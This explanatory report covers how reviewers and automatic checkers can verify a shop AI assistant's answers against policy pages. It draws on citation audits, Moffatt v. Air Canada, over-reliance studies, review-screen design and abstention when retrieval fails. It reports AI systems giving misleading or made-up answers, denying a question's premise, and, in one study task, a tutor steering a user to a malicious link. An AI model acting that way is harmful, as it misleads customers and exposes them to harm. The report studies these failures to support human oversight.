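Audits may differ most in how they treat partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real documents in models' answers to unsolved biomedical questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in another 46.7%, so either 37% or 84% of the citations were acceptable, depending on whether partial support counts. The answer "We accept opened headphones" would probably count as partly supported, but for this customer it is wrong. The study also found no detectable link between whether a citation was wrong and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, so a reviewer can't assume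 the citations are good because the rest of the answer is.

The SourceCheckup study found that medical answers with valid links were not always fully supported by their sources, even when the models used retrieval, according to *When fluency outpaces provenance*. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites a finding that up to 90% of language models' medical answers lack full support from their sources.

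Counting citations cannot replace reading them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and was right in 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro cited a source in 84.7% and was right in 93.7%. The study covered only six models, too few to detect a modest relationship between citation rate and accuracy, but it gives no reason to treat frequent citation as a sign of accuracy.

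When a system divides the work between several models, the reviewer has to check the final answer against the original document, because an earlier model's notes may be wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a system in which a "researcher" model invented a procedure for scheduling changes to Google's cloud software, including commands that do not exist in the documentation it cited. A second model then summarised the procedure in cautious terms. The summary matched the researcher's notes, so a reviewer who checked it only against those notes would have missed the error.

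These audits cover open-ended questions, mostly answered from the web. An assistant that answers from a few hundred pages of shop policy could do much better, or worse if those pages are full of exceptions. The shop would have to measure its own rate.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the reply quoted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's own page, which ruled out applications after travel.

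Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within days. Air Canada refused. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had linked to the right page.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, noting that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the page more than the chatbot. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

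Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody outside the company knows whether it used retrieval. The model may never have received the linked page. But a reviewer who compared the reply with that page would have found the contradiction in about a minute. The case is also evidence against leaving that comparison to customers, because Moffatt had the link but relied on the reply, and Rivers found that reasonable.

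### What an automatic checker can tell a reviewer

Software can carry out the third step of the check. A classifier trained on pairs of texts can label whether the passage implies a claim. Another option is a language model instructed to compare the claim with the passage and explain its verdict. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes validating and correcting each claim in a long medical answer and tracing it to its source.

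Checkers also make many mistakes. Onweller and colleagues cite AttributionBench, a 2024 test in which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro-F1 of 80%. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for unsupported claims and one for supported claims. Each score combines the share of those claims that the checker finds with how often it is right when it applies that label. Newer models may well do better, but they still disagree. In *OpenBioRQ*, a GLM model judged that 15.9% of citations were to the wrong paper and an Opus model judged that 10.6% were, so the two must have disagreed on at least about 250 citations.

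Checking a judge's accuracy takes a larger sample than people often use. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. If a reviewer finds 10 errors in 100 verdicts, the judge's true error rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%.

The chance that a flagged claim is actually unsupported depends on how many of the claims are unsupported. As an invented example, suppose a checker examines 1,000 claims, catching 80% of the unsupported ones and wrongly flagging 20% of the supported ones.

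| Unsupported claims | Flags that are right | Unflagged claims that are unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 of 260 (31%) | 20 of 740 (3%) |
| 400 | 320 of 440 (73%) | 80 of 560 (14%) |

If the shop's assistant is fairly good, as in the first row, more than two in three flags are false alarms. A flag is then a reason to open the passage, because deleting every flagged sentence would remove mostly sound ones. A clean result is more informative than a flag, but less so for a whole answer than for one claim. If each unflagged claim has a 3% chance of being unsupported and the errors are independent, an answer with five such claims has about a 13% chance of containing an unsupported one.

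Comparing the answer with the passages can't catch some faults. A checker will pass a limit that matches an out-of-date page, and one that tests only the claims in the answer will miss a condition the answer leaves out, such as the rule on opened headphones. A reviewer with two minutes for an unflagged answer should probably check the dates of the pages and read any sentence in the passages that contains "only", "unless" or "except".

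## How the display changes the reviewer's judgement

A customer bought a portable speaker from a shop eight days ago, opened it, and wants his money back because he doesn't like the sound. The shop's AI assistant drafts the reply "Yes, you have 14 days to return it." The shop's checking software finds the 14-day limit on the general returns page and the rule on the audio page that the shop accepts opened items only if they are faulty. But it compares the draft only with the 14-day limit and reports "Supported, 95% confidence".

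The reviewer's screen could show that report, the software's reasoning, the two sentences, or all of these. A reviewer who sees a confident "Supported" has little reason to read on, while one who sees only the two sentences has to work out the answer and will probably notice the word "opened". Approving the draft because of the report would be over-reliance, which means accepting the machine's wrong judgement when the person would have done better alone.

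### Passages or explanations

In an early comparison, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims and got 59% right. A second group also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia and got 73% right. A third group saw a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, with its verdict, and got 74% right. The third group took about one minute per claim, while the second took about two and a half.

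The averages combine very different results for right and wrong verdicts. When ChatGPT's verdict was right, people who read its explanation were right 87% of the time. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy fell to 35%, which is worse than guessing and worse than the 49% people scored on the same claims without help. People who read the paragraphs scored 54% on those claims. Readers of the explanations spent about as long on the wrong ones as on the right ones, which suggests they mostly weren't telling them apart.

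Si and colleagues tried two remedies. Showing the explanation and the paragraphs together took 2.7 minutes per claim, and accuracy was still only 43% when ChatGPT was wrong. Showing an argument for each side raised that figure to 56%, but accuracy when ChatGPT was right dropped from 87% to 73%. Only 16 participants used each display, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI's explanation by weighing the effort against what they gain from a right answer. In five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, but not in easy ones. Simpler explanations and higher pay for correct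 answers also reduced over-reliance.

On that account, the combined display in the ChatGPT experiment was bound to disappoint, because people could check the explanation only by reading the ten paragraphs. Reading them was already the whole task, so the explanation saved effort mainly for people who didn't check it.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments on what people should see when they handle only the cases that a machine finds difficult. The experiments used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the majority view served as the correct label.

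The researchers then built an automatic checker from a Gemini model. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they showed about each claim, and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1.

The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowd workers without help were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, so giving every sentence to people would have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the crowd's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the crowd's judgement for those 280 sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to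 89.3%.

The 1.6-point improvement amounts to about 30 sentences. The figures also imply that the checker was wrong about some 125 sentences above the threshold. No person would have reviewed these, so no display could have helped. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so it may work less well on other sentences, though a range of thresholds below 0.74 also did better than the checker alone.

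For the main comparison, new groups of about 72 people each rated low-confidence sentences under ten conditions. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the checker's output:

- One display had only the search queries and their results.
- Another added the quotes that the checker had selected, word for word and with links. The researchers called these quotes "evidence".
- Six displays used various combinations of the checker's reasoning, verdicts and confidence.
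- The last was a "debate" between two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

Search results with evidence raised average accuracy from 67.3% without help to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone. It was lowest with the debate, at 64.9%, perhaps because the debate had twice as much text as any other display.

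When the checker was right, people who saw the evidence display had an accuracy of 79.3%, against 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference too small to count as a gain, but there was no sign of harm. People who also saw the reasoning and verdicts reached 86% when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Their overall average of 69.8% implies that they were right only about 45% of the time in those cases. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. With the verdict alone, accuracy when the checker was wrong was lower than without help, but not significantly so.

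Warnings didn't prevent this over-reliance. The screen described the assistance as experimental and possibly misleading, and the instructions told raters to be critical of it. Money didn't prevent it either, unlike in the maze experiments. Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

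The results give only moderate support for the evidence display. If none of the nine displays had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about 19% of the time. The evidence display was significantly better than only two of the others, the debate and the verdict with confidence. Results were better in a follow-up with 264 people, whose majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, raising overall accuracy to 91.3%. But people from the earlier rounds could take part, so practice may explain part of the gain.

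The last round makes that more likely. By then the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, but the complete output, including verdict and confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

| Who judged the 280 low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
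|---|---|
| The checker | 87.7% |
| People without help, first round | 89.3% |
| People with evidence, follow-up round | 91.3% |
| Practised people without help, last round | 90.3% |
| Practised people with evidence, last round | 90.5% |

Every human figure in the table comes from a majority vote, but the shop would have one reviewer per answer. Individual raters in the follow-up round were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences. Using one such rater per sentence would give about 89.8% overall. Raters in that round completed 14.8 ratings an hour, or about four minutes each, so a vote among five people would take about 20 minutes of work per sentence.

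### Explanations that quote the evidence

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result about explanations in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 crowd workers eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a model's verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that workers could click to open on the same screen. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The model judged this false, with 31% certainty.

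A third of the participants also saw an explanation of the verdict that quoted the documents. Another third saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The rest saw only the verdict and the score. Participants then chose whether to use the model's prediction or do more research.

The study was set up so that the model was wrong about half the claims. People used its wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they saw an explanation of its certainty, and 35.5% when they saw neither. The explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance, but the study was planned to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one.

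The explanations did change how people used the documents. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Participants may have learned enough from the explanation to skip some documents. But a reviewer who stops after one document may miss the exception if it is in the other, as it is in the speaker case.

### Two candidate answers

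Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the Google DeepMind approach beyond fact-checking in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their 1,886 questions also covered expert knowledge, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. On the main test set, GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of questions correctly, and a majority vote of crowd workers answered 49.9% correctly. The best way of combining the two reached only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did not reliably identify those questions.

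On the questions where the model was least confident, some people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the rise from 19.3% to 24.6% was not statistically significant.

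When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people something specific to look for in a long text. People used the suggestions as a shortcut on tedious questions.

### How far the results agree

The studies measure over-reliance differently. Jain and colleagues asked whether a display made people less accurate than they were without help. Warren and colleagues asked whether explanations made people accept more wrong verdicts, but everyone in their study saw the verdict, so their result can't show whether hiding it would have been safer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues use "over-reliance" to describe a display that helped only when the model was right. By the definition used here, their results don't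 show over-reliance on average, because people were no less accurate with the suggestions than without them.

| Study | What people saw | Accuracy when the machine was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | No help | 61% | 49% |
| | Passages | 79% | 54% |
| | Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Jain and colleagues | No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| | Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
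| | Those with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% (implied) |
| Xu, Dahmani and colleagues | No AI help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| | Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |

In the first two studies, people scored seven or eight points higher with a verdict and reasoning than with plain evidence when the machine was right, and about 19 points lower when it was wrong. The better display therefore depends on how often the machine is right about the cases people see. On the figures from Si and colleagues, the explanation is better only if the machine is right more than about 70% of the time. On those from Jain and colleagues, the threshold is about 74%. ChatGPT's explanations were right 78% of the time, and people did slightly better with them than with the passages. The Gemini checker was right on about 60.5% of its low-confidence sentences, and for those people did better with the evidence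 display.

This calculation is rough. It counts both kinds of mistake equally, which a shop might not want to do, and it assumes that people would react to each display the same way however accurate the machine was. But it explains why a display that looks helpful in a trial on all answers could do harm when reviewers see only the difficult ones.

The result from Warren and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the other findings. They suggest that explanations that cite specific evidence make mistakes easier to notice, but the reasoning in the Google DeepMind displays also cited numbered quotes, and people over-relied on it. Differences in the task may matter more. Participants in the windmill study had only two documents to read and could reject a verdict without giving their own answer, whereas the Gemini raters had a much longer list of material and had to commit to a rating.

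The wording of the question may also matter. In early sessions of the windmill study, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true. People concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the model's output, so the researchers asked instead whether they would use the prediction. Only three sessions used the first question, but a shop probably wants its reviewers to concentrate on the documents. Its screen should therefore ask "Is this reply right for this customer?" rather than "Do you accept the software's verdict?"

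### An order for the review screen

These results suggest showing a reviewer the material in this order:

1. **The customer's question and the draft reply.** Reading the draft before the sources makes a vague answer easier to notice, as Rashkin and colleagues found with their raters.
2. **The relevant sentences from the passages**, next to each claim, with their headings and dates.
3. **A place to record a judgement**, and to note any condition that the reply leaves out.
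4. **The software's verdict**, if the shop shows it at all, with the sentence it relies on.

In the speaker example, the second step would show "Return items within 14 days of purchase" beside "We accept opened items only if they are faulty". The reviewer could then see the problem before learning that the software had missed it.

The sentences should be on the review screen. In the windmill study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. The tasks differed, so the screen may not explain the whole gap. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface built on the same idea. A reader who clicks a sentence first sees an overview of the evidence for and against it, then short excerpts, and then the source. The interface draws on every source cited in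 the answer, because those cited for other sentences often bear on the clicked one too. In the shop, this could bring up the audio page even if the draft cited only the general one.

Selected sentences can also mislead. If the software had found the 14-day limit but not the rule on opened items, an evidence display would make the wrong reply look sound even if it showed no verdict. In the Wikipedia experiment, people were less accurate when the ten paragraphs lacked some of the evidence they needed. So the reviewer still needs access to the full pages and the passages the system cut.

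Highlighting has a similar weakness. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes a tool for experts who check data that a model has extracted from scientific papers. For each item, the tool finds the three most relevant paragraphs and bolds matching words. This could save a reviewer a lot of reading, but it would also bold the irrelevant "five working days" on the shop's delivery page.

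The software can use the confidence score to choose cases for review, but it should probably hide the score from the reviewer, at least until the reviewer has decided. In the Google DeepMind experiments, confidence was useful for choosing which sentences people should see, but showing it to them beside the verdict did harm.

None of these studies tested the whole sequence. The full Google DeepMind display put the verdict above the quotes, so a verdict below them might do less harm.

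Breaking a reply into claims may also make the reviewer lose sight of the question. In another part of their study, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide each question into smaller ones, some of which it passed to people. In one case, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Accuracy on the deception cases fell to zero. A reviewer could make a similar mistake by confirming that the shop has a 14-day limit but forgetting that the customer opened the speaker. Keeping the customer's question at the top of the screen should help.

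### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

In the third step above, reviewers commit themselves before they see the verdict. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", a term for designs that make people think before they accept a machine's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which such designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but also on correct advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

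A first judgement can also be hard to give up. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that people ignored a correct suggestion on some long-text questions, apparently because they had already formed a strong opinion from their own reading. A reviewer who had approved the speaker reply might defend that decision when the software later pointed to the rule on opened items.

Whether reviewers should stand by their first judgement depends on how often the software is right in the cases they receive. If reviewers judge as accurately as the people who saw the evidence display, and the software is right 60.5% of the time, they will disagree with it in about 38% of cases and be right in two thirds of those disagreements, so they should usually keep their answer. If the software is right 90% of the time and reviewers behave in the same way, they will disagree in about 25% of cases and be right in only a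 quarter of them, so a disagreement is a good reason to read the passages again.

The shop can find out which situation it is in only if it records both judgements separately. This is perhaps the best argument for asking for the reviewer's judgement first. If the reviewer sees the verdict before deciding, the shop can't tell from the record whether agreement came from reading the passages or the verdict.

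Asking for the reviewer's judgement first on every answer would be slow. A sensible compromise is to ask first when the software's confidence is low or a mistake would be serious, and to show the verdict straight away on routine answers if the software has a good record on them.

### Crowd workers and professional reviewers

The participants in these experiments were mostly crowd workers with no special knowledge of what they were checking. Some in the Wikipedia experiment said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Returns staff know the shop's rules, so they should be harder to mislead about opened speakers. But when people in the Wikipedia experiment rejected a correct explanation, they were most often relying on their own knowledge or a guess. Staff who remember the old 30-day limit could reject a correct answer in the same way.

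The source material also differs. The Gemini raters checked single sentences against the open web, where they had to find evidence and decide whether to trust it. *Verified, not generated* (2026) considers a situation closer to the shop's, in which a model writes study materials from a course's own documents and a named expert checks them before release. It argues that a fixed set of documents makes checking easier because the expert only has to compare the text with known sources. The shop's reviewers would have the same advantage, but they also have to judge what a reply leaves out, which the sentence-by-sentence experiments don't cover.

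Professionals may also want to divide the work by importance. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), academic peer reviewers were reluctant to rely fully on AI to check a paper's citations. They suggested leaving the less important citations to the AI and reading those critical to the paper's argument themselves. In the shop, a reviewer might leave the payment method to the software and always read the passages on whether the customer can return the item. That is a reasonable use of limited time, but the peer reviewers' preference doesn't show that they would catch more errors this way.

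Practice probably matters at least as much as expertise. The raters who no longer benefited from evidence did about 28 ratings each in the last round, plus any they had done before. Returns staff could pass that number in their first week, so the shop should compare its displays again once they are used to the work.

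## When the search finds nothing or too little

A customer has opened a soundbar she bought from the shop six days ago. She asks, "Can I return it, and who pays the postage?" Under the rules on the general returns page, customers have 14 days to return an item and must pay the postage. Under those on the audio page, opened items can be returned only if they are faulty, but the model doesn't receive that page. The assistant is about to tell her that she can return the soundbar, which is wrong because she mentions no fault.

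The audio page could be absent because a search timed out, nobody loaded it, or the search missed it. The list of passages may look the same in all three cases. The passages do cover the postage, so the assistant could still answer that half of the question.

| Case | Signal | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search failed technically | An error, a timeout or an empty list | Retry | Tell the customer about the fault and escalate |
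| The collection lacks the answer | A wider search finds only related pages, or the shop's list of expected pages shows a gap | Abstain | Escalate, so that someone can answer and load the page |
| The answer is there, but the search missed it | A search with other words or without filters finds it | Widen the search | Treat the answer as missing |
| The passages cover only part of the question | One part has a supporting passage and another has none | Answer the covered part and name the gap | Escalate the rest |

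An empty list of search results often points to a fault. Embedding search returns the closest passages it has, even if none are relevant, unless the shop has set a minimum score or a filter has removed everything. If the search times out and the software treats this as a gap in the documents, the assistant will wrongly tell the customer that the shop has no policy.

The record should also distinguish technical failures from missing answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared commercial products and left technical failures out of the scores rather than counting them as abstentions, in which a system declines to answer or says that its documents lack the answer. In trial runs, the study's software for recognising abstentions failed silently and would have scored every abstention as a wrong answer.

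A reviewer who sees only the retrieved passages can't tell whether a missing page was never loaded or the search missed it. On *DECLINECRAFT*, a benchmark about the video game Minecraft, the search missed the target passage for 9% of the questions that the collection could answer (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026). Suppose the shop's search misses passages at the same rate, and 5% of its customers ask something that its documents don't cover. The retrieved passages will then lack the answer to about 14% of questions. In nearly two thirds of those cases the answer is in the collection, so it makes sense to search again before abstaining.

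Asking the customer for more detail helps when her question leaves out something the search needs. If she had written only "Can I return it?", the assistant could ask which product she means. None of the studies discussed here tested this step, so the case for it rests on common sense.

### Why a low similarity score is a weak signal

The simplest escalation rule, sending everything below a minimum similarity score to a reviewer, would escalate some questions that the retrieved pages answer and miss some that they don't. The message "it crackles and I want my money back" shares few words with the audio page that answers it, so that page might score only 0.62. For the soundbar question, the general returns page might score 0.90 even though the deciding rule is missing.

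The benchmark from Thakur and colleagues shows how easily the second error can arise. Each question opens with a short scene from the game, and some ask about an item the collection doesn't cover. For 71.3% of these unanswerable questions, the top five results included a passage used to write the scene. Such a passage is close to the query but doesn't mention the missing item. Customers create the same problem when they describe their purchase before asking their question.

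Retrieval scores may help show whether passages justify an answer, but their value may depend on how they are produced. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a checker to make this judgement. Its macro-F1, here an average over three labels, fell from 0.895 to 0.837 without retrieval scores among its inputs. But those scores came from the way the researchers had built their benchmark. When they substituted scores from an ordinary keyword search, the macro-F1 was 0.835, no better than with no scores.

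A score also belongs to a single passage, while an answer may depend on several together.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test for the whole set of passages. The passages are sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in them. "Plausible" means that the answer could answer the question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer in advance, so software can apply it while a customer waits.

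Two of their examples show how strict the test is.

Suppose a user asks where Bob was born, and the search returns a passage showing that his mother was born in New York. This is insufficient, because Bob may have been born somewhere else. The context would be sufficient if it also showed that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Neither of these facts is enough alone, so checking one passage at a time would miss the answer.

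Suppose a user asks what country Ali lives in, and a retrieved passage says that he lives in Paris. This context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas, although many people would answer France. It becomes sufficient if another passage says that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, since no train runs there from Texas.

The answer A′ doesn't have to be true. The shop's lapsed 2024 page would be sufficient context for answering that the limit is 30 days, so other checks are needed to catch misleading passages like that one.

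Joren and colleagues then had a language model apply the test. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on all but about eight of 115 cases (93%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%. Without the example, agreement was 87%.

The checker from Qiu and colleagues also receives a draft answer, which it labels supported, refuted or insufficiently supported. A model first compares the answer with each passage, and a second step combines the results, including any disagreement between passages. The researchers tested it on 4,026 examples built from questions that often need facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They removed a necessary fact from some examples and altered the answer in others so that the passages contradicted it. The checker reached a macro-F1 of 0.895, compared with 0.652 for averaging the separate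 passage results and 0.728 for GPT-4o as a judge. A simpler model that read all the passages at once reached 0.889, so most of the gain seems to come from judging the passages together.

The order reversed on HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers, where GPT-4o scored 0.739 at finding unsafe answers and the specialised checker scored 0.334. A shop would need to test either one on its own questions before relying on it.

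### Why not abstain every time?

Joren and colleagues argue against making a model abstain whenever the context is insufficient, because large models still gave correct answers in 35% to 62% of such cases. Those rates come from 2024 models and are out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures.

Musique is a set of questions that each require several facts. The rater judged the context insufficient for 277 of the 500 questions (55.4%), and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those correctly. That is about 170 correct answers, compared with about 186 from the questions with sufficient context. If GPT-4o always abstained when the context was insufficient, it would lose nearly half of all its correct answers.

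Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of these successes. Some were guesses with good odds, such as answers to yes-or-no questions. In others, the passages supplied one step of the reasoning and the model supplied the rest. The rater also mislabelled some cases.

Their alternative combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. To measure confidence, they asked commercial models for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past cases, uses the label and the confidence to estimate the risk that the answer is wrong. The system abstains when that risk is too high.

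Suppose the fitted formula were:

log-odds that the answer is right = −3 + 4 × confidence + 1.5 × sufficiency

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and the system answers when the chance of being right is at least 65%. These numbers are invented.

| Confidence | Sufficient context | Chance of being right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | 71% | Answer |
| 0.60 | No | 35% | Abstain |
| 0.95 | No | 69% | Answer |
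| 0.40 | Yes | 52% | Abstain |

The simple rule would have discarded the answer in the third row and let through the doubtful one in the fourth. Raising the 65% limit lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers without abstaining or escalating, but it should raise selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. Where to set the limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

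Using the sufficiency label together with confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised selective accuracy by more than 10 points for Gemma 27B at the most cautious settings on one dataset, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. It made no difference for Gemma on Musique, because the fitted formula gave the label no weight.

The argument against always abstaining is weaker for the shop. General knowledge can help a model answer a trivia question, but it can't include a small shop's current rule on opened soundbars. A model with 95% confidence may be repeating what most shops do. Joren and colleagues also report results on the 115 human-labeled cases, which they describe as challenging and dependent on context. When the context was insufficient, the models were right only 8% to 23% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave about 5 correct answers and 21 wrong ones in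 52 such cases, so always abstaining would have done more good than harm. For claims about its own policies, the shop should probably require sufficient context however confident the model is.

### More searching, fewer admissions

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. The researchers don't name the dataset behind these figures. Other tables in the paper imply that Claude answered about half or more of every dataset correctly, which leaves little or no room for a 52% abstention rate, so the direction of the change is safer to cite than its size.

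Thakur and colleagues found the opposite in October 2026. They gave the search 2,642 pages of the Minecraft wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025, and used a model to write 700 questions that those pages answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented later. One of the 300 is about how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions, so the assistant should say that it lacks the answer.

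The study tested 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, giving 40 configurations. None was a current flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the repeated-search condition, the model could request up to two more rounds of search if it rated the passages insufficient.

| Average over 40 configurations | No search | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions on which the model admitted the gap | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
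| Answerable questions that the model attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

The two studies count different things. Joren and colleagues used questions that have answers, and the passages supplied many of those answers, so part of the fall in abstentions was an improvement. The 17.1% and 56.4% figures cover only questions that the models should have declined. The models and prompts also differ, so neither result refutes the other.

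Repeated search matters more for the shop, because widening the search is the natural response to a missing page. Searching again reduced the rate of admitted gaps by 10 points and raised accuracy by less than one point. If both kinds of error count equally, the losses outweigh the gains once more than about 7% of questions are unanswerable. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The shop's assistant could likewise answer from a rule on opened laptops when the page it needs is missing.

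Extra material may account for part of this. When 11 of the models received ten passages from a single search instead of five, the rate at which they admitted gaps fell from 56.8% to 51.7%. The experiment can't separate the effect of extra material from that of the new queries. A careful organization would widen the search once and have a separate checker judge the result, though none of these studies tested that arrangement.

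The benchmark doesn't count every refusal as an admission that the model lacks the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points, when the correct figure is 4. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial, and it made up 13.8% of responses to unanswerable questions after one search. A shop's assistant would make a similar mistake if it found no page on returning opened soundbars and told a customer, "We have no restriction on opened soundbars, so you can return yours."

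Neither a model's size nor its release date showed a significant link with how often it reported gaps, so choosing a larger or newer model is no remedy. Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized model, reported 83.3% of gaps after one search while still attempting 95.7% of answerable questions. Training a model to abstain can leave too many answerable questions unattempted. Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained this way, reported 89.3% of gaps but attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions.

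### How often products decline

Commercial products differ even more than models do. Do Rosario and colleagues collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions, loaded all the documents into three products, and asked each product every question three times. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. These gaps were accidental, but the researchers kept them as a test, which gave each product 54 chances to decline to answer.

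| Product | Answered despite the gap | Declined, all questions | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 11.1% | 97.5% |
| OpenAI | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 0.2% | 97.0% |

The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product has the lowest rate in the second column. They declare the conflict and have published their logs, and OpenAI's product has the best overall score in their test. CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI differ by only one question in that column, three against four, which is no evidence that either is better. Gemini's rate is too far from the others to be chance, but it ran on one of Google's cheaper Flash models with minimal reasoning, so the result may not hold for other versions.

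Prompts don't explain Gemini's result. The Gemini and OpenAI products both received an instruction that told them how to decline, while CustomGPT.ai's did not.

Of Gemini's 53 answers, 33 were correct, because the facts were in its training data. Gemini had the highest share of correct answers overall, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it. If it answered questions about a shop's private policies the same way, it would probably make up the answers, although the researchers didn't test private documents.

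Their logs also show the limits of a rule of abstaining only when the search returns nothing. CustomGPT.ai's product seems to follow something close to this rule, since 89% of its abstentions, leaving aside the 18 gaps, came with no citations. But 98% of its wrong answers did cite sources, so the rule would have stopped almost none of them.

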